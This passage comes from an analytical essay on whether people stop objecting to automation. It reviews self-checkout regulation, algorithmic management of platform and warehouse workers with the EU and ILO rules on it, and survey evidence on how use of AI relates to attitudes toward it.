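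This suggests that the shops hadn't wanted the machines mainly to make shopping faster. If they had, self-checkout should have been worth keeping with an attendant for every three machines, and most of these shops evidently thought it wasn't. They also had other reasons to give it up. Staff had to work out which locked items the machines could sell, and the 15-item limit was hard to apply when bottle deposits appeared as separate lines on the bill. The retailers were also nervous because the ordinance lets people sue over violations.

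The retailers reported longer lines and fewer open lanes, and some said the rules would affect whether they opened more shops in the city. Union representatives said their members had a lighter workload and that service and safety had improved. Both sides have an interest in how the rules are judged, and the city doesn't seem to have asked shoppers directly.

The union's other evidence is weak. Its press release *Costa Mesa Self-Checkout Regulation Ordinance Advances Despite Grocery Industry Opposition* (2026) quotes a Vons supermarket worker who visited five Long Beach stores and found them all obeying the law, but a store also obeys the law if it turns off all its self-checkout machines.

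Complaints about queues after self-checkouts close are also hard to interpret. They may come from shoppers who now see self-checkout as normal and feel its closure as a loss, much as earlier shoppers felt the loss of the cashier. That would be good evidence that their baseline had moved. But even people who never liked the machines dislike long queues. Some shoppers may simply resent losing the choice between machine and cashier, as the Dutch railway travellers did when only the machine was left.

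Long Beach would be a good place to test whether losing self-checkout machines makes people more or less wary of other automation. Most of the city's machines disappeared within a year, for reasons unrelated to any particular shopper's opinions, while shops in nearby cities kept theirs. A survey could ask people on both sides of the city boundary whether they miss the machines and what they think of AI in offices and government. Any effect should show up as a difference between the two groups' answers.

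### Most people adapt, and a few organize

The laws are compatible with normalization, because they reflect what organized groups did, and most shoppers belong to no such group. When the Long Beach proposal first came before the council, it drew 36 public comments in a city of about 450,000 people. Speakers at the meeting favoured it by 16 to 7, while written comments ran 8 to 5 against. This is roughly what one would expect if a union and a trade association had each mobilized their supporters and almost nobody else had commented.

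The dates count against the stronger claim that resistance fades as a machine becomes ordinary. Oregon's initiative failed in 2020, and the laws passed in 2025 and 2026, after almost every grocery store had installed self-checkouts. Shoppers could have grown more relaxed about the machines over those years without the unions becoming less effective. By then the unions could also cite theft, an argument that appealed to people who didn't care about cashiers' jobs.

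The demands got milder, however. Oregon's unions wanted to limit each shop to two machines. According to Legal Newsline, Rhode Island's 2023 bill would have allowed eight, with one staffed lane for each machine, and the 2025 version six, with one staffed lane for every two. The act that passed has no cap and requires one staffed lane for every three machines. In California, the successor to the failed state bill dropped the earlier bill's ratio and included a requirement for only one staffed till.

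The campaigners may have come to see self-checkout as normal and now objected only to understaffing. Jose Perez, the president of Local 324, praised the Santa Ana ordinance for "protecting the use of technology". But ordinary bargaining is a simpler explanation, since sponsors usually compromise until a bill can pass. Either way, the resulting laws allow the machines and regulate how many staff must be near them.

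The resistance came from grocery workers, whose jobs were at stake and who already had a union and allies on the council. They didn't need most shoppers to be angry. This matters for the larger hypothesis because it shows that a public used to machines can still end up with laws against some uses of them, if a group with a strong interest is organized enough to ask for them.

That condition may not last, because a grocery workers' union gets its dues and its power to strike from people who work in grocery stores. If AI took over most of their work, the union would have few members left. Shoppers could still file complaints, since Rhode Island's act lets any customer report a store that breaks the rules, but they would have to care enough to do it.

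## Workplace case: management by algorithm

The grocery workers who campaigned against self-checkout were defending their tasks. Many other workers have kept their tasks but are now partly managed by software, which assigns what they do next, scores their performance and sometimes fires them. The software takes over some of a manager's authority along with the work. Refusing automation also has worse consequences for these workers than for consumers: a driver who ignores the app may lose her income, while a bank customer who avoids the cash machine waits for a teller.

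### What the software does

Employers have always had to direct workers, evaluate them, and punish or reward them. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on how employers use software for these purposes and finds two methods for each purpose. The examples are from that review.

| Purpose | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recommend | Uber pressed drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
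| Direct | Restrict | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the ride |
| Evaluate | Record | A warehouse scanner tracked lateness and fruitless searches, and alerted a manager if a worker's score stayed low |
| Evaluate | Rate | A company merged ratings from managers, peers and clients into one "kharma" score, and high scorers got better access to projects |
| Discipline | Replace | Ride-hailing platforms cut off drivers whose ratings fell too low |
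| Discipline | Reward | Employers give instant rewards and borrow from game design to make work feel like fun |

Assembly lines also set the pace of work, and company rulebooks decided who got promoted. Kellogg and colleagues think software differs from both because it gathers far more data, gives feedback immediately, responds to what many people are doing, and is hard to understand. A supervisor's review might come months after a mistake, whereas the warehouse scanner updated a worker's score all day. Employers have good reason to measure so closely. The delivery company UPS could save almost $15 million by cutting one minute from each driver's day.

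Workers often don't know what data their employer holds or how to challenge it. Companies keep the details secret, and even experts struggle to interpret some machine-learning systems. In Amazon's large warehouses, software had goods shelved wherever there was space instead of keeping similar things together. Workers therefore couldn't use their own knowledge to find an item, even when the system broke down. If experience no longer helps, employers need experienced workers less, and those workers lose some of their influence.

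### How widespread it is

The best figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 kinds of tool. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one. The average for the four European countries was 79%, and Japan's figure was 40%, according to a summary, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

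The practice is less dramatic than these numbers suggest, because the OECD defined it so broadly that any firm using software to draw up work schedules counts. Tools that evaluate workers are much less common outside the United States, at 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had a tool for punishing poor performance and 23% had one for rewarding good performance. But American firms tend to use many of these tools together, and more than three-quarters of managers there reported ten or more.

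A newer survey gives a lower figure for Europe. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU used AI or algorithmic management. The poll left out the largest companies and the OECD's definition is very broad, so the lower figure doesn't mean that use has fallen since the OECD's survey.

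In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used them had at least one concern. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by not being able to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). Aloisi and De Stefano report that nearly half of surveyed EU employers distrust AI for staffing decisions.

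Workers who don't know that software sets their shifts can't accept or reject the arrangement. *Algorithmic management*, UNI Europa's account of a survey of about 1,400 European workers, describes one in three as "left in the dark". UNI Europa is a union federation and has an interest in that result, so the exact share may not be reliable.

### Consent as a game

In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago. *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), his book about the factory, argues that the operators worked as hard as they did because they had made a game of it. The factory paid by the piece, and operators competed to beat their quotas, which they called "making out". Winning brought extra pay and the respect of the other operators, and it made the shift go faster. Burawoy argued that people can't play a game and question its rules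 at the same time, so the workers consented to the factory's rules by playing, whatever they thought of its owners.

*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) applies Burawoy's ideas to algorithmic management and places it in a longer history of workplace control. Early factories relied mainly on close supervision, strict discipline and the threat of unemployment. Later factories used more elaborate methods to get workers to cooperate, still backed by coercion.

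Lindsey Cameron, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, found something similar in a seven-year qualitative study of the ride-hailing industry. *The Making of the “Good Bad” Job* (Cameron, 2024) reports that many drivers liked the work and found choice in it, although most researchers expected an app that standardises and monitors every trip to make the job miserable.

Cameron's explanation is that the app divides the work into many small encounters between driver and software. *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, an earlier version of the paper, argues that this lets drivers make choices more often. A driver can turn the app off, move to a busier part of town or decline a ride. *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the research, says these choices help drivers feel that they have a say and help the company by keeping drivers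 online.

Some drivers mostly followed the app's suggestions, while others manipulated their input to the system, for instance by declining several rides in a row in the hope of pushing up the fare. Although these behaviours are practically opposite, Cameron found that both led drivers to put enthusiastic effort into work that served the company and let them see themselves as skilful.

Cameron uses "consent" to mean this active participation, which isn't the same as acceptance. A driver could play the game well and still vote for a law against the company. This consent keeps the work going without anyone having to decide that the arrangement is acceptable. Cameron thinks it can also hide what is wrong with the job, so it may delay objections even if it doesn't remove them.

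The Dutch railway travellers were about as content with a choice between two machines as with a choice that included a person. Drivers likewise can respond to the app in many ways but have very little say over how it works.

A qualitative study can show how consent arises, but not what share of drivers feel it. Drivers may also like the work for simpler reasons, such as being able to choose their hours or having only worse jobs to go back to. The theory counts both obeying the app and manipulating it as routes to consent, so it is hard to say what a driver could do, short of leaving or organizing, that would be evidence against it. Cameron would presumably reply that she relies on how drivers described their work, and many described it with some pride.

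Workers may also begin to feel the pride before their first trip. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) reports that platforms attract workers with talk of entrepreneurship and self-empowerment, but that many workers have a very different experience. If workers come to object as that promise fails, experience would make them less accepting over time.

### Workarounds, log-offs and courts

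Kellogg and colleagues call workers' resistance to this software "algoactivism". It includes individual workarounds, organizing on platforms, legal action, and efforts to change how people talk about the software.

Salespeople at a telecommunications company quietly resisted software that recommended which customers to approach. The software didn't show the reasons for its recommendations, which often conflicted with the salespeople's own judgment. They earned commission, so bad advice cost them money. They pretended to follow the recommendations, which led to conflict with the company, and the company eventually fired many of them.

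Drivers have also acted together. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps at the same time so that the software would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. A few minutes later they switched the apps back on and took the better-paid rides. They had to coordinate and understand the system well, so they clearly weren't going along with it unthinkingly. But they wanted higher fares, and they all went back to working for the app afterwards. This fits Cameron's account of manipulation as part of the game, although drivers who have learned to act together over fares could use the same skill for something larger.

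Fear of losing their accounts can keep platform workers from refusing work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe research by their employer, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. In its survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had ever deactivated their account, and companies later cleared nearly half of them of wrongdoing. Drivers in a dozen countries told its researchers they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

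Software can also punish collective action without a manager ordering it. Deliveroo's system in Italy reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled this unlawful. A foreman might have known why a rider was absent and sympathised. Kellogg and colleagues describe platforms where workers can't message one another and may never speak to a human manager, which makes it harder to find out whether anyone else is angry. Algorithmic management could therefore weaken resistance without making workers object any less.

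Workers and regulators have nevertheless won some large cases. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for Glovo, a delivery app, were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company. In 2026 a Milan court put the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. That August, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. The Dutch case is the most relevant to disempowerment because it was about who made the decision to fire drivers.

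Objections can also matter before a firm installs anything. The OECD asked managers at firms without such tools why they had none. Cost ranked first in every country, and staff resistance ranked second everywhere except the United States, where lack of skills did. The managers had no obvious reason to invent staff resistance, though they may find it convenient to blame their staff. Their answers suggest that workers sometimes stop the software at the stage domestication researchers call appropriation, before anyone can get used to it.

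### The law in December 2026

The European Union passed the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave its 27 members until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. As Simet and Bacciarelli describe it, the directive:

- presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise;
- requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge them;
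- allows only a human being to suspend or fire someone;
- makes platforms consult workers' representatives before changing their systems;
- gives workers a private channel in which to talk and organize.

Workers can also contest decisions that affect their conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Only four EU countries met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't even published a draft.

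This delay does not necessarily show indifference to algorithmic management, since governments are often late with European laws that have nothing to do with automation. Germany, for example, has paid a €34 million fine for its delay in protecting whistle-blowers. Some German politicians also want to go further than the directive. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has called for a draft law and suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. Food delivery platforms in Germany use subcontractors, so a courier may be employed by a subcontractor rather than by the platform.

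The directive covers only platform work, so it leaves out most of the people in the OECD's survey. The EU's AI Act and data protection law give some protection to a warehouse worker whose scanner sets her pace, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with privacy rules and still impose unreasonable targets. The European Parliament has called for wider rules, and its research service published *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (EPRS, 2025). An EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups adopted its own roadmap in March (EESC, 2026). The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, and the commissioner in charge hoped it would be adopted in early December. Parliament and the member states would then still have to agree on it.

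The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026 by a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is weaker than the EU's directive on who decides. It requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems before hiring them. A worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her. If a platform withholds her pay or deactivates her account, she can ask for a review "as appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement". Software may therefore fire her before a person looks at the case. Even the EU's stricter rule, which requires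 a human to approve each dismissal, may not achieve much if that person has too many cases to consider each one carefully.

The treaty isn't in force yet. It takes effect twelve months after the ILO registers the second ratification, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister in September to press for ratification, as BWI's *Mauritius* reports.

Unions pushed hard for these rules, as they did for the self-checkout laws. *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), describes more than eight years of campaigning. The campaign didn't fade even as ride-hailing and delivery apps became part of ordinary life. But here too the campaigners settled for regulating the software. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* states that the treaty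 doesn't prohibit any particular business model.

### Who gains the authority

Algorithmic management clearly takes some influence from workers, but so far much of that influence seems to go to other people rather than to machines. Managers surveyed by the OECD reported that the tools gave them more autonomy in their decisions. A company that owns the software, chooses its targets and can switch it off has gained control over its workforce. Workers and employers have long fought over such control, and a union can at least identify the company that holds it.

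Management by algorithm does more than shift power from workers to employers. Some managers can't follow the software's logic or say who is responsible for its mistakes. If a firm fires people for reasons that nobody there can explain, its managers have lost some control too. They could still remove the software, but competition might make that expensive, as Duvenaud expects.

Automating management also removes supervisors who might refuse orders. In Duvenaud's example, a would-be president has to win over soldiers, who can disobey him. A company that wants to punish strikers similarly needs supervisors willing to do it, unless software cuts the strikers' shifts automatically. Each supervisor has only a little power to refuse, and few people would think of it as a check on anything. It is close to the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it is lost when the supervisor's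 job is automated.

Logging off together could work because the company still needs people to drive the cars. Software has made individual drivers easier to replace, since platforms can recruit quickly from a large pool, but it hasn't removed the need for drivers. If the cars drove themselves, the drivers at Reagan National couldn't change the fare by logging off.

### Whether years of it wear objections down

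The evidence so far does not show whether workers' opinions of management by algorithm change over time. Cameron studied the industry for seven years but did not measure each driver's objections at the start and again at the end. The OECD surveyed managers, and Human Rights Watch's figures cover what happened to drivers, not how their opinions changed. A good test would ask the same workers the same questions for several years, starting before the software arrived, and keep asking those who quit.

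Leaving out people who quit can badly distort this kind of research. Suppose 100 drivers join a platform and 50 of them strongly object to how it treats them. Over two years, 40 of the objectors and 20 of the others leave. Of the 40 drivers who remain, 10 object, so the share of objectors has fallen from 50% to 25% even though no driver has changed her mind. Anyone who interviews experienced drivers faces the same problem.

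Indirect evidence suggests that the discomfort doesn't simply go away. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that associates algorithmic monitoring of performance with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Employers may have installed more monitoring in jobs that were already stressful, so the software isn't necessarily the cause. Still, the association is a reason not to assume that quiet workers are content. In the weather study, the cold kept making people gloomy for years after they stopped remarking on it, and may never have stopped.

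Workers may also come to accept software because they had a say in it, rather than out of habit. In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs without losing the productivity gains. The OECD thinks consultation can also make workers more accepting of new technology. Nearly two-thirds of firms in its survey said they consult workers or their representatives about these tools, but Aloisi and De Stefano warn that telling people about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence. They want unions to bargain over whether employers introduce the software at all and how it works. Workers who had agreed to a system on those terms might object to it very little, but they would have lost much less control than the drivers who learned to play along with theirs.

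## Surveys: whether people who use AI object to it less

Researchers know more about how opinions of AI in general have changed than about how workers' opinions of algorithmic management have changed. Pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions since before ChatGPT existed, and a few researchers have surveyed the same people more than once. If using AI makes people object to it less, their answers should show some sign of it.

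### Concern came first, then use

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows their answers (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026) alongside the share of adults who use ChatGPT, which comes from other Pew surveys (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

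| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT by then, so using it probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Use then more than doubled in three years, but concern barely changed.

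Pew changed the wording of its ChatGPT question in 2026, which may account for some of the most recent rise in use, but other polls also show rapid growth. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, and the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%.

People may have become much more used to AI even though their concern held steady. AI could do far more in 2026 than in 2023, so they weren't rating the same thing each year. Their baseline may have kept moving, so that each year they stopped minding the previous year's AI and worried about whatever was new. Or they may have held the same opinion throughout.

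Asking about fixed tasks would help to tell these apart, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes close to this. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did a worse job than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. It hardly changed for recommending whom to hire. So people do revise their views of particular machines, but they didn't become happier about the consequences, since the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 75% to 79%.

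In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, which looked like habituation. It then rose to 39% in 2026, although more people than before considered themselves knowledgeable about AI.

Age groups have also moved in different directions. In Pew's surveys, concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it peaked at 59% in 2023 and has since fallen to 47%. The fall in the older group is consistent with habituation, but concern rose in the younger group, which has more exposure to AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT. Neither trend follows the same individuals, because someone who was 28 in 2021 had left the youngest group by 2026.

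Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought so, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. YouGov (2026) found majorities for "too quickly" among Democrats, independents and Republicans, though adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to find the pace about right (28% against 18%). Gottfried and colleagues let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, but 63% chose "too quickly". That option matters because people who have never thought about the speed of AI may still pick an answer when a pollster offers only three.

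Attitudes to robots had earlier shifted in a similar way. *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel, 2019) compared surveys of about 80,000 people in 27 European countries between 2012 and 2017. Most people still viewed robots favourably in 2017, but less so than in 2012, and the drop was especially marked for robots at work. Robots were spreading through European industry in those years, but most Europeans had never used one, so the surveys are better evidence of how hearing about robots affects attitudes than of how living with them does.

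### People who like AI choose to use it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted in June and July 2026, found that people who used AI more were less likely to expect it to harm the country. Among those who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users, who had used it at most a few times that month, and 29% of heavy users.

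A gap like this can appear even if using AI has no effect on whether people like it, because people who already like AI may be more likely to try it. Suppose that half of 1,000 people like AI, half don't, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second try a chatbot, then 80% of users like AI, compared with 20% of non-users.

Now suppose that employers start requiring chatbots, and 200 more of the people who dislike AI begin to use one. Nobody has changed their mind, but the share of users who like AI drops from 80% to 57%, and the share of non-users who like it rises from 20% to 33%. A pollster might wrongly conclude that experience had soured users on AI and that non-users had warmed to it. The selection problem can therefore make using AI appear to raise or lower people's opinion of it, depending on who has started lately. Pew's yearly question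 avoids this problem by covering all adults, but for the same reason it doesn't show how using AI affects users' opinions.

Pollsters sometimes treat these comparisons as evidence of cause. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that greater familiarity with AI might be the reason. A month later, 73% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. They were about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64 and more pessimistic than those over 65. Young people presumably hadn't become less familiar with AI since 2024, so familiarity alone may not explain their views.

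In a panel, researchers question the same people more than once, which solves part of the problem. They can compare how opinions changed among people who took up AI and among people who didn't. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups and of news that reached both equally. But someone might start using AI because she was already warming to it, or because she moved to a job that changed her views in other ways. To rule that out, researchers have to assign people to use AI or not.

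### Going back to the same people

In the Annenberg panel survey, 1,241 people answered both in early 2026 and about four months later. On average, their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed, but their opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points.

Opposition rose by about as much among heavy users (from 48% to 60%) as among people who didn't use AI (from 53% to 64%). Familiarity with chatbots evidently didn't stop people from developing a new objection to the AI industry. But the published tables group people by whether they used AI at the time of each survey, so they don't show whether people who started using it between surveys changed their minds.

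The panel also shows that AI use is hard to measure. The share of adults who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two surveys, while the share using it almost every day fell. Some people may have tried AI in the spring and lost interest, or they may not remember their use accurately. Many also encounter AI without seeking it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than use chatbots, and that another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

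Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up a 2024 experiment by an earlier team. That team had assigned some people to use an AI system for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as talking through personal struggles or managing stress. The others carried on as normal. Suh and colleagues went back to 114 of these people a year later. Positive attitudes to AI averaged 3.71 on a five-point scale among those assigned to use it and 3.55 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

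Five weeks of extra AI use had no detectable lasting effect. But the groups had only 69 and 45 members, and a study this size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The comparison group was also free to use AI, so the experiment compared more use with less.

Both groups changed over the 14 months between the first and last surveys. Their average dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, which is still low. Their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. Suh and colleagues conclude that people's feelings about AI, both good and bad, faded as they came to depend on it more, which sounds a lot like normalization.

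However, the negative score may mean the opposite. The questionnaire's designers score its negative statements in reverse, so a higher number means a more favourable view. If Suh and colleagues kept that convention, the group had come to view AI less favourably by both measures while relying on it more. There is some evidence that they did, because both scores rose during the five-week experiment and fell over the following year. People who mostly agree with praise of AI would also be unlikely to agree, on balance, with complaints about it. Depending on the scoring, the same result supports either fading feelings about AI or growing dislike of it.

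*From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland each February from 2024 to 2026. The surveys received about 2,000 responses, 1,314 of them from students. (The paper's stated total of 1,665 excludes non-teaching staff.) On a five-point scale, students' agreement that they had experience with tools such as ChatGPT rose by 0.39 points, but their agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.26 points, all of it between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

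This resembles the national pattern, but within a group that was clearly using AI. However, Gerard and colleagues recruited a new sample each year and let earlier participants take part again, so the students of 2026 may have arrived at university with lower opinions of AI rather than losing their enthusiasm there. The paper is also inconsistent about whether students came to favour restricting AI in coursework, so it doesn't show whether their lower opinions led them to want rules.

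As people use AI more, they may become more accepting of it in some respects but not in others. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff on a German campus over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On an eight-point scale, ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9, while ratings of how safely it handles data fell from 5.9 to 4.9. The share who considered AI use at work "not cheating" rose from 57% to 70%. The share who considered it cheating in academic theses fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%.

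In a group of 23, each person accounts for more than four percentage points, and the participants weren't all the same people each time, so the thesis figure could have varied by chance. Still, it makes sense that people who use something every day would learn both its strengths and its weaknesses. If so, a single question about whether they feel positive or negative about it would miss most of what they had learned.

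### Their own chatbot and everybody's AI

Everyday use matters to gradual disempowerment only if people's approval of their own AI tools extends to AI's wider role. Someone can be fond of their chatbot and still not want AI to assess their taxes.

In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly three in five users reported a productivity benefit. But only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Even if everyone in that 16% also reported a productivity benefit, nearly half of the people who reported one didn't expect AI to have a positive effect on society.

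In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) looked at the same question task by task. They asked 289 American AI users how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, money and mental health, for 2,601 ratings in total.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who had not (odds ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.71). If 40% of people who had never used AI for a task wanted it to do a lot or all of the work, this odds ratio would imply about 49% among people who had. The difference is modest, and causation could run in either direction, because people presumably try AI first on the tasks they are happy to hand over.

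The true effect could also be larger than the figure suggests. Wheeler and colleagues held constant how much each person trusted AI with the task, and trust was a much stronger predictor than use. If using AI builds trust, and trust makes people want to delegate, then holding trust constant leaves out part of the effect of use.

Experience using AI for a particular task went with wanting to delegate that task. But once the researchers had accounted for other factors, neither general chatbot use nor overall attitude to AI was clearly linked to how much people wanted to delegate. This is only weak evidence against broad spillover, because everyone in the sample had used AI, and more than half used it daily, so the study couldn't compare users with people who had never used it.

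These were also tasks that people would choose to have an AI do for them. Many participants still wanted a say, and one asked the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only about 9% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep that kind of control, perhaps because people take it for granted when the appointment is theirs. An AI that decides whether someone gets a benefit acts on somebody else's behalf, and the applicant can't assume it will ask her first.

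*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed surveys of the American public from 2018 and 2020 about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who were familiar with AI and similar technologies were more supportive of all of these except weapons. People who had used ride-sharing apps, and so were used to handing over the driving, were more positive about self-driving cars. This is close to the hypothesis, because a small everyday delegation was associated with approval of a larger one.

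But familiarity also lowered support. People were less supportive of AI in their own lives, especially for tasks they already knew how to do. A driver, for example, knows what can go wrong on the road and may also enjoy driving. If that pattern holds, cashiers would object to a machine at the till more than shoppers do. The weapons result matters because weapons were the use furthest from daily life, and familiarity seemed to make little difference to how people viewed them.

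The Annenberg survey allows a wider comparison. The figures in the table are from June and July 2026, except those for government services, which the pollsters asked about only in the spring.

| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for government services | 40% | 33% | 24% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
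| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country as a whole and on government services. In the spring survey, 36% of heavy users expected AI to make government services more effective, compared with 12% of non-users. This is the best evidence here for spillover, because it concerns AI in an institution rather than on somebody's phone. The selection problem applies to these figures too, but they are what we would expect if using a chatbot made AI in a tax office seem less strange.

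The differences disappear on jobs and privacy. Even among heavy users, 63% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and only 6% say it has done too much. So people who feel warmly towards AI don't feel that way about everything connected with it, and many still want it restrained. Someone who expects AI to make an office more efficient may still want a person to answer for its decisions.

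Respondents at Ulster similarly distinguished between using AI and being under its authority. Nearly half strongly disagreed that they trusted AI to mark assignments, and this trust did not detectably change as AI use grew over three years.

Researchers had noticed this dependence on context well before these surveys. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that assists human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces judgement or threatens their rights. They also note that "acceptance" in this literature means willingness to use AI, so a study that reports rising acceptance may have found only that more people will use a tool, whatever they think of its place in society. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that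 could take over most human work.

### What a quiet answer means

About 37% of Americans told Pew in 2026 they were as excited about AI as they were concerned. Some of them must have weighed the benefits against the risks, but others may be resigned to where AI is heading.

Draper and Turow's idea of digital resignation grew out of an argument about privacy. Marketers had long maintained that people who give companies their data consider the discounts and free services they get in return a fair trade. Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested this in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of American adults. They found that 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept that they had little control.

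These people still wanted something else, but only their response to the first statement showed it. Their behaviour alone would have suggested that they were happy with the bargain, and when given the second statement, they agreed that they had come to "accept" their situation.

Draper and Turow blame resignation on corporate practices such as writing in jargon that few customers can follow and giving the name "privacy policy" to a document that often explains how a company will share people's data. If they are right, people can become more resigned as they encounter more of these practices, and milder survey answers over the years might reflect lost hope rather than growing comfort. The heavy users in the Annenberg survey could be an example. Some 69% of them expect AI to damage privacy, yet they use it many times a month. They may think AI is worth the loss of privacy, or that their data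 will leak whatever they do.

Pollsters could adapt the two statements to AI by asking people whether they want humans to have the final say over important decisions, and whether they have come to accept that they will have little influence over how institutions use AI. Someone who agreed with both would be resigned, while someone who agreed only with the second would be closer to acceptance. Asking the same people both questions every year would show whether they were losing their objections or had only stopped voicing them.

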